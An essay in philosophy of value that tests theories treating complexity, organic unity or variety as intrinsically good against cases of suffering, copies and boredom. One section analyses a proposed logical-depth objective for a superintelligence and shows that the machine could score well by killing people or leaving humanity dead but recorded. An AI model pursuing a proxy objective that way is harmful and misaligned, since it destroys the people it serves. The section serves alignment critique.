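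Vidal and Delahaye accept a similar implication when they discuss dictatorship. To choose between a dictatorship and a democracy that are about equally complex now, they would compare how well each preserves complexity and creates more of it. If totalitarian societies proved better at this, "then they should be preferred". They believe the opposite, because democracies seem much more favorable to diversity, art, science and human flourishing. They may well be right, but on their theory the suffering of a dictator's prisoners would count against him only if it made his society less complex.

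They also consider whether a murderer deserves respect for being as complex as anyone else. They answer that the question takes into account only one person and one imperative. The murderer has destroyed a complex being and may destroy others, and leaving him free would disrupt society. Executing him would destroy his complexity as well, so they favor preserving both him and the society around him. The policy is humane, but their reason for it is strange, because it makes murder wrong for much the same reason as burning down a library. On this view, the victim's terror adds to the wrong only if it damages something complex.

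The theory also seems to imply that a genius is worth more than an average person. Vidal and Delahaye admit this but set it aside. They say that people generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that denying this would create serious social and political difficulties. They add that equal rights seem most compatible with democracy, and hence with "global social efficiency". If they mean that equal rights produce more complexity, the case for equal rights would fail wherever inequality produced more. If they mean that people are equally valuable, they need another principle, because people differ in logical depth.

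### Nozick's organic unity

The philosopher Robert Nozick had proposed a related but more tentative theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He suggested that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, by which he meant how tightly it unifies diverse material. This differs from Moore's principle of organic unities. Wang's *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity* (2007) describes Nozick's theory in detail.

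Organic unity increases with diversity at a given level of unity, and with unity at a given level of diversity. A heap has very little because it "just lies there like a lump", while a piece of music has a lot because it relates many different tones to one another. Nozick ranked people above other animals, animals above plants and plants above rocks, and thought degrees of organic unity matched this ranking.

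A critic of hedonium could use this theory, since a galaxy of identical blissful brains contains almost no diversity. Random noise also has little value on this theory, because nothing unifies it. The theory differs from one based on logical depth. The grooves of a phonograph record have the same structure as the music stored in them, but Nozick thought that the record, as a physical object, need not have an especially high degree of organic unity. The record's logical depth, however, would be about the same as the music's, because calculating one from the other takes little work.

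Wang reports Simon Hailwood's objection that Nozick did not explain in enough detail how unity and diversity are related. Suppose a street market scores 2 for unity and 9 for diversity, and a string quartet scores 5 for each. The market ranks higher if we add the scores (11 to 10), but the quartet ranks higher if we multiply them (25 to 18). Both methods fit Nozick's description, because the result rises whenever either score rises.

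A well-organized system of torture seems to be a counterexample to the theory that organic unity is good in itself. Its guards, doctors, informers and clerks do very different jobs, all directed toward one end, so it has a high degree of organic unity, and a more efficient system might have even more. The theory also needs to account for things that are worse than nothing. A pile of sand has almost no organic unity, but it is far better than a torture chamber.

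Moore counted pleasure in someone's suffering as part of a bad whole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*. He could do so because he didn't identify value with unity. If value is simply unity in diversity, a close fit between a torturer's pleasure and the victim's pain should make the whole better.

A defender of Nozick might answer that torture breaks up the victim's mind and life, and that a person has more organic unity than an institution. The system would then destroy more organic unity than it contained. This may be true of many real cases. But a victim could keep a clear mind and a coherent sense of their life throughout, and the torture would still be terrible.

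Nozick would have been more than happy if organic unity accounted for 90 percent of the differences in intrinsic value, and he thought even 60 percent would be a significant start, so he could treat torture as an exception. But a theory that got agony wrong would be a dangerous guide to the long-term future, even if it was right about rocks, plants and paintings.

One of Nozick's own conditions also counts against treating organic unity as the whole of value. He held that values are things to bring about, maintain, save from destruction and prize. A system of torture can be well organized, but nobody should maintain or prize it for that reason.

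### Other theories based on complexity

Zenil thinks logical depth offers too little guidance about everyday choices. It clearly supports funding science and building museums, but it gives little help in deciding whether to donate to charity or torture an animal. Killing a neighbor may or may not increase the world's logical depth. Bitcoin mining does increase it, because the calculations can't be shortened, but the main result is wasted electricity. Vidal and Delahaye had cited Bitcoin's transaction record as a concrete link between logical depth and intrinsic value.

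Zenil also worries that no example could count against the theory. Whenever an action seems to reduce depth, a defender can say it will eventually increase depth in a way nobody can foresee. Zenil compares this to the religious argument that we can't see the whole plan. Another worry is that people may become irrelevant if machines someday become better than people at producing depth. Zenil instead recommends a mixed approach in which complexity gives only a general direction, and people make everyday decisions by rules whose consequences they can work through step by step.

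In *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, published in the *Journal of Big History*, Solis (2022) tries to exclude harmful complexity from the start. Solis argues that people should perpetuate and enhance "net positive" complex systems, along with things that carry deep meaning or new knowledge. Complex systems have features such as many interacting parts without central control and behavior that nobody could predict from the parts alone. Brains and ecosystems qualify, but novels, symphonies and microprocessors do not. Solis thinks a great novel's value depends on what it means to somebody, since an alien who found it would see only paper with ink marks.

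On Solis's theory, a complex system is not net positive if it intentionally or needlessly harms others, or if it is a simpler organism, such as smallpox or malaria, that substantially harms more complex ones. Solis mentions the misery that such organisms cause. With these exceptions, a civilization of torturers is not net positive, but only if misery is a harm in its own right. If harm just means lost complexity, the theory has the same problem with suffering as Vidal and Delahaye's.

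Solis also connects suffering with disorder. There are more ways for a living thing to be unwell than to be well, just as there are more ways for a bedroom to be messy than tidy. But a torture chamber that works perfectly is also highly ordered, and it causes suffering.

Solis argues that complex systems have intrinsic value because without them there would be no moral agents, and so no ethics. But being necessary for ethics makes them valuable as a means to something else. The Sun is just as necessary, and Solis excludes it from moral concern only because nobody can significantly affect it.

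In *Life's Complex Specified Information Is a Kind of Value*, published in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, Keas and Gould (2026) use "complex" to mean improbable. In their terms, an airplane has complex specified information because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its parts could fly. They say the same about genes that code for working proteins and about a universe whose laws permit life. They suggest that value is primarily "normative rarity", which roughly means meeting a standard that few possibilities meet.

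Rarity alone can't distinguish the best futures from the worst. If we rank a billion possible futures with no ties, only one is the best and only one is the worst. A thumbscrew also has to meet tight specifications, as a violin does. So the standard being met has to be a good one. Keas and Gould could reply that they treat life's information as a kind of value alongside moral, aesthetic and epistemic value, so a thumbscrew can work well and still be evil. That position is sensible, but it doesn't imply that a future full of working devices is good overall.

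### Logical depth as a goal for a superintelligence

In *Proposal*, a post on LessWrong, the author asked what an omnipotent machine should optimize, and suggested logical depth relative to human history. Let u be a description of the universe and h a description of humanity when the machine receives its goal. D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is the depth that remains for somebody who already has h. The machine would maximize

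D(u/h) / D(u)

A commenter suspected that this machine might use human brains just to store the results of enormous calculations. *Proposal* replied by considering a machine that kills people and replaces them with a very fast program for solving logic puzzles, and expected the score to fall because D(u) would increase. But knowing about humanity doesn't help with arbitrary logic puzzles, so D(u/h) would increase by about the same amount. If D(u) is 1,000, D(u/h) is 400, and the puzzles add 9,000 to each, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.94. The machine therefore has a reason to kill everyone.

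The author's next version, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, uses a difference instead:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

In the same example, g is 600 both before and after the machine adds the puzzles. The machine no longer gains anything by replacing people with the program, but it doesn't necessarily lose anything either.

A worse problem is that a machine could get almost the highest possible score even if everyone were dead. One way to produce u is to produce h first and then do the remaining work, so D(u) can't be much more than D(h) + D(u/h). Therefore g can't be much more than D(h). The machine could come close to that limit by keeping a complete record of humanity and making sure that the rest of the universe was shallow. D(u) would then be about D(h), and D(u/h) would be close to zero.

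*Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* expressed the hope that a function of this kind would promote human freedom, because people's choices are among the most computationally complex things they do. But a record of past choices would satisfy this function about as well as letting people make new ones. The discussion also raised the possibility that the most ethical outcome is very simple, in which case a machine that sought depth would miss it.

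### What a defender can still hold

A more cautious defender could treat complexity as one good among several. Thomas Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) supports such pluralism, though not complexity in particular. Hurka sees no good reason to prefer theories with only a few modest values. He thinks there is an immense variety of plausible intrinsic values. Philosophers should unify these where they can, he thinks, but not by ignoring values that seem compelling. This counts against reducing all value to logical depth as much as it counts against hedonism, and it allows complexity to be one of many intrinsic values.

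Suppose complexity can add at most 10 points to a world's value. The uninhabited society would then be worth at most 10, and if the suffering in the miserable civilization is worth −100, that civilization would be worth at most −90. Many people could accept both results.

But the limit is important. If complexity added even a hundredth of a point per star without limit, a hundred billion stars of machinery would add a billion points, enough to outweigh the suffering in nearly ten million such civilizations. A pluralist has to explain why complexity stops adding value at some point, or accept that enough machinery can make up for any amount of agony.

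Vidal and Delahaye mention a weaker use of their idea, to explain why people value what they do. Organized complexity might draw people to music and old buildings even if it isn't what makes those things good. The test cases don't count against this claim, but the claim gives no reason to create a complex future.

A defender could also reject the intuitions behind the test cases. Humans are social animals, and perhaps they care too much about feelings and too little about everything else. No example can refute somebody who accepts that a galaxy of agony is good if it is deep enough. But Vidal and Delahaye would have difficulty taking this position, because they think a universal ethics should justify values that all human societies share, such as health, friendship and the condemnation of murder. They also count it in their theory's favor that it fits common beliefs about endangered species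 and works of art. If these beliefs are evidence, Vidal and Delahaye need a reason to ignore the equally common belief that agony is bad for the person who feels it, whatever it does to the world's complexity.

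## Working out when variety adds value

Even people who reject complexity as a good in itself may prefer a galaxy of different happy people to a galaxy of copies of one happy person. They may think that variety helps people, that it is a sign of freedom, or that good things are worth more when they differ from one another, without thinking that variety is good wherever it occurs. Each of these claims needs its own argument.

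### What people mean when they praise diversity

Bouville (2007), in *Is diversity good?*, separated six ideas that writers on university admissions had run together, sometimes several in one article. Each has a counterpart in arguments about the future:

| Diversity as | At a university | In a whole future |
|---|---|---|
| **Description** | Few engineering students are women. | A galaxy contains sixty kinds of society. |
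| **Symmetry** | Half of engineers should be women because half the population is. | Every planet should have the same mix of societies as the galaxy. |
| **Intrinsic good** | A mixed class is better even if nothing follows from it. | A varied galaxy is better even if nobody is better off. |
| **Means** | Mixed teams of engineers invent more designs. | Varied societies are less likely to make the same fatal mistake. |
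| **Symptom** | Few women enroll because families and teachers discourage them. | Everyone lives alike because a ruler punishes dissent. |
| **Side effect** | A country short of engineers recruits more women. | People who can settle where they like found different societies. |

A description can't justify a policy without a judgment about what is good. On symmetry, Bouville sees no reason why a part should have the same proportions as the whole.

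Claims about means are the easiest to check, because researchers can compare mixed teams with uniform ones and see which design better products. But evidence about one kind of diversity doesn't carry over to another. Growing many kinds of crops may protect a planet from famine, while using many kinds of electrical plugs is only inconvenient. Bouville also found a circular argument in research on college students. The research held that meeting varied classmates prepares students for a varied society, which he said assumes that a varied society is good. His objection is a little unfair, since students may have to live in such a society whether it is good or not, but it would be a good reply to someone deciding what kind of society to build.

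If uniformity is only a symptom, adding variety does not fix the underlying problem. A university could become more diverse by expelling white students at random, which Bouville calls utterly absurd. A dictator could order every town to wear a different costume without making anyone freer. Bouville recommends that people who find the underlying problem stop talking about diversity and deal with it. Similar reasoning applies when variety is a side effect, because an argument for letting people settle where they like is an argument for freedom, whether or not they end up living differently.

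Bouville turns to Moore's isolation test to examine whether diversity is good in itself. He supposes that diversity is the only good, or the most important one. If most people are smart and healthy, we would then have to promote stupidity and sickness, and we would have to put more women in prison, where they are a minority. Diversity is therefore at most one good among several. Moore's own test, however, asked what a thing would be worth if nothing else existed, whereas Bouville asks what we should do if nothing else mattered as much.

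Another of Bouville's examples is closer to Moore's. A man and a woman have led essentially the same life, and many men differ from this man more than she does. Bouville concludes that a difference of sex has little or no value once we set aside the differences in experience that usually come with it. We can test variety the same way by imagining sixty kinds of machine in a galaxy with nobody in it. If that variety seems worthless, any value variety has is conditional.

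Bouville adds that if diversity matters only enough to break ties, we can ignore it. That may be true in hiring, since two candidates are rarely equal in every other way. The argument is less convincing for a civilization deciding which minds to create. Copies of one happy person could be exactly as happy as the same number of different people, so a tie-breaker might determine whether the galaxy is filled with copies or with different people.

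Anyone who wants variety has to say which differences count. Bouville asks why skin color should matter more than hair color. A history of discrimination is a good answer in politics, but it can't explain why one difference would be good in itself and the other wouldn't. If every difference counts, giving each brain in a galaxy of identical blissful brains its own serial number would be enough to make the galaxy varied.

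### Leibniz's library and Brentano's principle

In *Theodicy* (1710), which defends God's goodness despite the evil in the world, Leibniz gives a famous argument for variety. He was answering Pierre Bayle, who had objected that a God with infinite love of virtue would make people practice it without vice. In section 124, Leibniz replies that virtue is the noblest quality of created things but not the only good one. He says that Midas was less rich when he had only gold, and that it would be unreasonable to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil, sing only the airs from one opera, or eat only partridges.

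In all these examples, somebody misses out. The owner of the library can't read Homer, and the diner gets tired of partridge. A thousand copies of Virgil would be useful in a thousand schools, because each would have different readers. A galaxy of happy copies may be more like the schools than the library, since each copy has its own life to enjoy.

Leibniz also uses variety to excuse bad things. He argues that God's wisdom required a world with bodies and creatures without reason as well as rational creatures, and that vice "entered in by this door". Even if a world with many kinds of good things is better than a world with only one kind, it doesn't follow that adding vice or misery improves it.

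The philosopher Franz Brentano's narrower principle, the goodness of variety, holds that, other things being equal, a combination of two different goods is better than a combination of two goods of the same kind. An hour of music and an hour of conversation may be better together than two hours of either, even if each hour would be equally good alone. The principle compares combinations of goods, so it gives no reason to welcome a second kind of pain. Chisholm's *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986) set out Brentano's theory of value and developed its consequences for the problem of evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*, he suggested at the end of the book that all the evil in the world might either enhance some good or be defeated by a larger whole, but thought that a wise defender of God would admit to not knowing whether this is so.

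We can build Brentano's idea into a theory in more than one way. In *Value Theory*, Hurka explains that we can either treat variety as a good feature of the whole collection or say that an extra unit of a good adds more value when we have less of it. To illustrate the second approach, suppose the value of each good is the square root of its amount, and somebody has 16 units to divide. Putting them all into music gives √16 = 4. Dividing them equally among music, friendship, knowledge and sport gives 4 × √4 = 8. The varied life is worth twice as much, although the calculation contains no separate term for variety.

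Hurka also finds it plausible at first sight that it is better to choose one good and achieve as much of it as possible. If the value of each good were the square of its amount, the musician would score 256 and the all-rounder 64. Some people do admire a great pianist with few other abilities more than someone who is fairly good at four things. Similar disagreements arise about groups. One may admire ancient Greece for excelling in many fields, or think a world with many species better than one with a few, even if every species is equally valuable.

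### A hundred lives for Alice

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) asks whether many copies of a good life are worth more than one. He imagines that Alice, Bob and several others are 21 and terminally ill, but their brains are intact. We have just enough time to scan them, and can then run them as software in simulated worlds where they will live long and happy lives. Kent assumes for the sake of argument that the software would be conscious and that all the lives would be equally good.

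Suppose we can either run N different people's lives once each or run Alice's life N times. Each run of Alice's life would be identical, down to the results of any random experiment she performed. No copy would know about the others, and nobody outside would ever see or hear from any of them. Kent also considers whether the lives should run at the same time or one after another, and finds no good reason to prefer either.

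If each life has value V and we add up the values, both options are worth NV. But copying Alice would probably take fewer resources, because one scan is enough for any number of runs. Suppose that a scan takes 10 units of resources and a run takes 1. With 110 units, we could run 10 different people or 100 copies of Alice. Anyone who counts every run in full should choose the 100 copies.

Kent describes two ways to resist this. Replication futility is the view that running Alice's life N times is no better than running it once. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that doing so is less valuable than running N different lives. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices would be less interesting, and less good to have created, than one with a billion different people.

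Kent concedes that the usual explanation for diminishing returns doesn't fit. The eleventh orange is worth less to us than the first because we get tired of oranges, but we can't get tired of Alices we never meet, and each Alice lives her life as if for the first time. "Less interesting" may describe how the universe looks to someone viewing it from outside, which nobody in the example can do. Kent also suggests that it may seem unjust to give Alice N lives and Bob none. This is a good reason to scan Bob, but it is about fairness and wouldn't apply if Alice were the only patient.

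If we do discount copies, Kent argues, we must also discount near-copies. Suppose that a glitch briefly makes one pixel in Alice's field of vision slightly the wrong shade. If an exact copy of her life adds almost nothing, a copy with this glitch can't add much more. Otherwise, an AI told to avoid identical lives could fill the universe with Alices who differed by one pixel.

The AI would therefore need a measure of how different two lives are, and a rule for how the value of a population depends on those differences. Kent supplies neither. He warns that people could use such a measure to dehumanize groups they dislike, and thinks the measure might reasonably treat any two people alive today as infinitely different. He is less sure about treating two worker ants or two sheep this way.

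Discounting could also help with the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the result that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Kent points out that if the barely worthwhile lives had to be drab in much the same way, a huge number of them might be worth little more than a few. But he assumes throughout the experiment that every life is worth living, so he doesn't say what to do about copies of a bad life.

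### Copying a brain in pain

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers somebody about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. On the view he calls Duplication, the copy would have a painful experience of its own. On the view he calls Unification, the two brains would share a single experience, so making the copy would add no pain. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

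He also points out that the universe may well be infinite. If so, random processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were also true, we could never cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience we might cause would exist anyway.

In a mailing-list discussion, Bruno (2008) called this argument "wishful thinking". It does seem odd to work out how many experiences exist by asking which answer would suit ethics. But Bostrom has another argument, about evidence. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvins. In an infinite universe, a few observers will mistakenly find 3.1 kelvins. We have reason to trust our reading because far more observers get the correct result than the wrong one. If each possible experience occurred only once, however many brains had it, correct readings would be no more common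 than mistaken ones.

Duplication is a claim about how many experiences there are, so it doesn't refute Kent. He notes that someone could accept that the copies of Alice have separate experiences and still think the repeats add no value. But Bostrom's example is a problem for this position too. If a distant duplicate doesn't make torture any less wrong, it is hard to see why it should make the victim's pain count for less.

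Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes that if you can't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you are, the two deserve equal moral weight, though its author has trouble accepting some of the consequences. This principle rules out counting the first Alice in full and the eleventh for less, but it allows a discount that applies equally to every Alice. A hundred Alices could each count for a tenth, giving a total of 10.

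### Three ways to put variety into a formula

Let W be the total welfare in a future, with suffering as a negative number, and let D be the effective number of kinds of things in it. The simplest formula adds them:

V = W + kD

Here k is the value of each kind. Suppose that W = −100, k = 2 and D = 60. Then V = −100 + 120 = +20, so the variety outweighs the misery, even if all sixty kinds are kinds of pain. A torturer who invents a method that adds one unit of suffering and one new kind of pain raises V by 1.

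People reject this result because the variety doesn't help those who are suffering. If we counted only kinds of pleasure, the torturer's new pains would add no value, but sixty brief pleasures could still offset the agony. Leibniz's excuse for vice has a similar form. He held that the happiness of rational creatures is one of God's aims but not the only one, so a loss of happiness can be worth accepting for the sake of other goods.

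A second formula multiplies:

V = W × D

A galaxy with nobody in it now scores zero, however varied its machines are, and variety can't make a miserable future good. But if W = −10, tripling the variety, D, from 1 to 3 changes V from −10 to −30, even though nobody suffers more. Few people would think the situation of ten hospital patients in equally severe pain was three times as bad if they had three diseases between them instead of one. Three diseases might be harder to treat, but W would already include any extra suffering this caused.

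The formula can also give strange results for happy futures. A future with W = 100 and D = 2 scores 200, while one with W = 10 and D = 30 scores 300, so people could lose nine tenths of their welfare and the future would still count as better. We could avoid these results by letting variety at most double the value of the good things in a future, without changing the value of the bad things. If a future contains 10 units of pleasure and 110 of pain, variety could then raise its value from −100 to −90 at most.

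The third formula gives no points for variety as such, but discounts copies. If one life has a value of v, then n copies of it are worth

V = v√n

With v = 1, 100 different good lives count as 100, while 100 copies of one good life count as 10. In the example with 110 units of resources, 10 different people and 100 Alices have the same total value. A critic of a galaxy of identical blissful brains may like this formula, because each new copy adds less value than the one before.

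With v = −1, however, 100 copies of one agony count as only 10 agonies. If we could rescue either 100 identical victims or 11 different ones in equally severe pain, we would have to choose the 11. A torturer with 100 different victims could improve the total value from −100 to −10 by making their memories and personalities identical. Hardly anyone would accept this, because every victim would still be in as much pain as before.

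The discount also makes the badness of a person's pain depend on how many others feel the same pain. If a million copies of somebody's agony already exist in distant galaxies, one more adds √1,000,001 − √1,000,000, or about 0.0005 times as much badness as the first. We would have to search the universe for duplicates before we could know how much it matters to stop someone's torture. Anyone who adds up value faces a similar problem in an infinite universe, since one more agony doesn't change an infinite total, but the discount creates the problem with only a million copies.

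### Counting bad copies in full

The obvious fix is to keep the discount for good copies and count bad ones in full. A hundred copies of a good life would still count as 10, and a hundred copies of an agony would count as −100.

But most lives contain both good and bad. Suppose each Alice has 10 units of pleasure and 1 unit of pain. If we discount repeated pleasure but not repeated pain, n copies of her life are worth 10√n − n. One copy is worth 9, 25 copies are worth 25, 100 copies are worth nothing, and 400 are worth −200. On this rule, it would be better to have no Alices than 400 of them, even though each has ten times as much pleasure as pain and is glad to be alive.

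We can avoid this by working out the net value of each life first and discounting only copies of lives that are good overall. The 400 Alices are then worth 9 × √400 = 180. However, the result now depends heavily on where we draw the line between good and bad lives. Raising 100 copies from −1 to 0 would add 100 points, while raising the same copies from 0 to +1 would add only 10.

Many people think that pain is worse than equally intense pleasure is good. Hurka finds a moderate version of this view attractive, on which relieving pain has some priority over providing pleasure. With the discount, this priority grows with the number of copies. The ratio is 10 to 1 for a hundred copies and 1,000 to 1 for a million.

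The difference is also hard to justify. If repeating a good life adds little value because it adds nothing new to the universe, then repeating an agony should matter little for the same reason. A defender may answer that novelty matters when we are choosing what to create, whereas each person in pain has a claim to relief, even if somebody else has the same pain. This explains why bad copies should count in full. But if someone is about to delete a happy Alice who already exists, she has a claim too, and it doesn't seem weaker because 99 other Alices would make the same claim.

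Hurka makes a related point about averages. Some people think a career in sports or art is better if it ends near its peak than if it continues through a long decline, so the average value of achievements may matter as well as the total. But nobody thinks that adding a mild pain to a severe one makes things better by lowering the average severity. Achievements and feelings may therefore add up differently. For example, a hundred Alices who independently prove the same theorem have discovered little more than one Alice would have, but if they each have a headache, there are a hundred headaches to relieve.

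This is a better reason for a discount, but it applies only to achievements, not to feelings, whether good or bad. Alice's pleasures and pains would both count in full, and only her discoveries would lose value when other copies repeated them. A hedonist, who gives discoveries no value of their own, would still have no reason to prefer different people to copies.

Someone could count every life in full and add a bonus for variety among good lives. If the bonus could at most double their value, 100 different good lives would be worth up to 200. A hundred copies of one good life would be worth 100, and a hundred copies of an agony would be worth −100. This gives a reason to prefer different people when they need about the same resources as copies, but it doesn't rule out a galaxy of copies if each copy needs few enough resources. With the 110 units of resources, 10 different people would be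 worth at most 20, while the 100 Alices would still be worth 100.

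## Judging whether fun theory makes this mistake

In a series of blog posts in 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky set out fun theory, his account of what would keep a very long life worth living. The posts are the best-known source of the argument that a repetitive future would be a terrible loss. They mostly avoid treating complexity as good in itself, but some passages come close, and several readers have taken the argument to be about how complex or interesting a future is.

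### Removing one value at a time

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of value unless it inherits human morality in detail. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand, but he thinks minds without human values are very unlikely to produce such a galaxy.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one, to show how much could go wrong. A mind without boredom replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another pursues the feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third lacks only concern for subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that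 such a mind is possible, but he thinks a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be."

The third case is Bostrom's uninhabited society with excellent scientists. Yudkowsky gives this future no credit for their discoveries, however deep and varied. He therefore rejects Vidal and Delahaye's view that deeply complex things have value even with nobody around.

*Value is Fragile* ends with a list of what a reader probably wants from the future. The list begins with sentient beings who have enjoyable experiences. It then adds that the experiences shouldn't be the same one over and over, that they should involve more than pleasant feelings, and that the beings should learn, discover and choose freely. The essay doesn't describe a complex civilization full of suffering, but such a civilization wouldn't meet these conditions. On this list, variety counts only among experiences that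 somebody already enjoys, so having sixty kinds of agony wouldn't make the civilization any better.

The claim that losing one value can ruin everything is harder to defend. The mind that replays its best experience is presumably very happy. A hedonist would rate its future highly, and a pluralist might think it has one important good and lacks several others. We could conclude that its future is worth almost nothing only if we multiplied the values together and gave novelty a score near zero. Yudkowsky asserts something like this without arguing for it. Forethought, which also multiplies values, allows that a future far short of the best could still be wonderful in absolute terms.

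### Table legs

*Complex Novelty* (2008) begins with Peer, an uploaded man in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that, he wrote over three hundred comic operas, proved new results in mathematics and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. A program called his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and he has found every one engrossing. Yudkowsky finds the passage "utterly horrifying".

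Yudkowsky objects that another table leg teaches Peer nothing he didn't learn from the others. He illustrates this with the Rubik's Cube. Solving a first Cube can teach someone that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, or that some positions are impossible to reach. A second Cube may still be fun, but it will be less of a revelation. A larger Cube would be more complex by some measures, because it has more possible positions, but it would probably teach less than the first one did.

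This raises the worry that a very long life would run out of things to learn. Yudkowsky answers that smarter minds learn faster but can also understand more. A chimpanzee can't get bored with the Cube's deeper lessons because it can't learn them. He thinks only problems between the trivial and the impossible are fun, and that these may be a tiny share of the problems a mind can represent. Suppose a mind of size N can represent 2ᴺ problems and only N² of them are fun. If N is 100, 10,000 problems out of about 10³⁰ are fun. Almost none of the problems would be fun, however complex they were, but a larger mind would still have more fun ones.

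He also appeals to the Busy Beaver numbers, which give the most steps a simple computer with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. The first five are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No single program can calculate them all, so Yudkowsky suggests that the sequence may contain endless new insights. He calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, and he knows readers may not want to study slightly larger computers forever. One commenter asked what use it would be to solve the 254th case. Another couldn't see why the nth irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than the nth table leg. They have a point, because although the Busy Beaver numbers might show that the supply of complexity is endless, we would still need a reason to care about it.

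Yudkowsky comes closest to the mistake when he discusses Peer's happiness. Peer changed himself to enjoy woodwork, so he isn't bored. Yudkowsky objects that carving table legs is "not a worthy use of a human-level intelligence". He seems to be judging an activity by how much of the brain it needs. A retired surgeon who spends her days on jigsaw puzzles isn't using her training either, but anyone who thinks she is wasting her life should be able to say what she is missing.

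Yudkowsky can say that Peer is missing out on learning. This counts against Peer's life only if learning is good for him even though he no longer wants it. Many pluralists believe that, but hedonists don't. Whether or not it is true, this claim is about what is good for Peer, and it doesn't imply that complexity has value when nobody learns from it.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky relied too much on learning to explain fun. One wondered whether he would be unwilling to carve even the four legs he needed for a table, and asked for some respect for "the sheer human pleasure of doing things". Another said he had confused insight with fun, since becoming a champion runner takes relatively little insight. A game designer disagreed and said that fun is about learning new skills. Runners do learn skills, but if every enjoyable activity counts as learning, Peer's carving may count too.

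### What should never become boring

*In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as perhaps the three most important human qualities. Yudkowsky uses "boredom" to mean a desire for a steady supply of new things to learn. Changing the color of a few pixels in a level of Super Mario Brothers doesn't make it a new game. The trivial variety created by giving identical brains different serial numbers wouldn't satisfy that desire either.

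Random noise doesn't help either, because something is novel in his sense only if it contains a lesson. He imagines aliens who get bored much more easily than we do. He thinks we would find their civilization needlessly chaotic, because they would never play one game long enough to get good at it.

Novelty also has to come at the right level. People shouldn't get bored with breathing or obeying the laws of physics, which are repetitive but make more interesting activities possible. They also shouldn't get bored with the most general things, such as changing their beliefs to fit the evidence or caring about sentient minds instead of paperclips. Yudkowsky wants novelty in between, in the games people play, the problems they work on and the art they make.

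He illustrates the difference with a conscious version of the chess computer Deep Blue. It enjoys every game because it always faces new positions and new opponents. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program and finds that it has been running the same few routines all along, though the games are as varied as ever. Whether the machine's life looks repetitive depends on the level at which we describe it, and we have to know what matters in that life to choose a level.

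The rule about caring for sentient minds is the best evidence that Yudkowsky doesn't value variety for its own sake. A civilization that wanted as much variety as possible would have to vary its morals too, and might try cruelty after a thousand years of kindness. Under Yudkowsky's rule, people can invent new games and new kinds of friendship, but they shouldn't look for an alternative to caring about one another.

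Yudkowsky doesn't expect other minds to share this kind of boredom. He thinks a paperclip maximizer, for example, would stop exploring once further searching no longer helped it make paperclips. A commenter objected that fruit flies and the coast guard search in similar patterns because those patterns are mathematically efficient, so something like boredom may be common. If so, Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about how much other minds would explore, though exploring for efficiency doesn't require anyone to enjoy it.

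Robin Hanson asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Many people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, he said, and want a new car mainly for the status. One commenter replied that even these people would find life unbearable if it became as repetitive as a single video game level. Another commenter pointed out that some people play Mario Kart thousands of times and that bowling isn't boring to bowlers. Giving them an elaborate new game instead would waste resources. If novelty matters because people enjoy it, this commenter is right, and a good future would let bowlers keep bowling.

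One remark in *In Praise of Boredom* does invite confusion. Yudkowsky writes that two species with similar kinds of boredom might find each other's civilizations "mutually worthy of tourism". He is discussing which aliens we could get along with, not ranking futures, and a civilization that is fascinating to visit could still be miserable to live in.

### Why readers thought it was about being interesting

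*Value is Fragile* repeatedly describes the bad futures as dull. Yudkowsky says that a future without human values will probably end up "looking dull". He even calls the mind with false discoveries "boring and repetitive", although it feels constant novelty and its delusions might all be different. The problem with those delusions is that they are false. An older LessWrong entry on his thesis likewise says that a future without human values might be "just a dull, boring loss". A reader who started with these descriptions could easily conclude that the remedy is to make the future interesting.

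Several commenters took the word literally. Tim Tyler replied that a machine capable of fusion and space travel could hardly be dull, which is a good answer to Yudkowsky's wording but not to his intended point. Another reader thought that a few paperclip maximizers in different galaxies, with slightly different ideas of what a paperclip is, might be quite interesting.

In the discussion, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that an evolved alien species would be very likely to have something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to have a human kind of boredom, and unlikely to have a sense of humor. For a paperclip maximizer, he rated pleasure and pain as moderately likely and the other two as unlikely. A commenter asked what a sense of humor had to do with whether a civilization is complex and interesting. It may have very little to do with that, but Yudkowsky included humor because people value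 it and would miss it in an equally complex future without jokes.

Hanson's disagreement is more serious and isn't about complexity. He had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still rejected the conclusion. Hanson (2025) restated his objections in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that their reasoning proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants whose values change, including humans whose culture changes. He also doubts that joy and happiness are rare among possible minds. If joy is common, a future without human values might contain a great deal of welfare, which would greatly weaken the claim that such a future would be worth almost nothing.

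The passages that Hanson quotes from the book are less open to misreading than *Value is Fragile*. They predict that powerful AIs would not choose to build "a future full of happy, free people", which is hard to mistake for a complaint that the future would lack intricacy.

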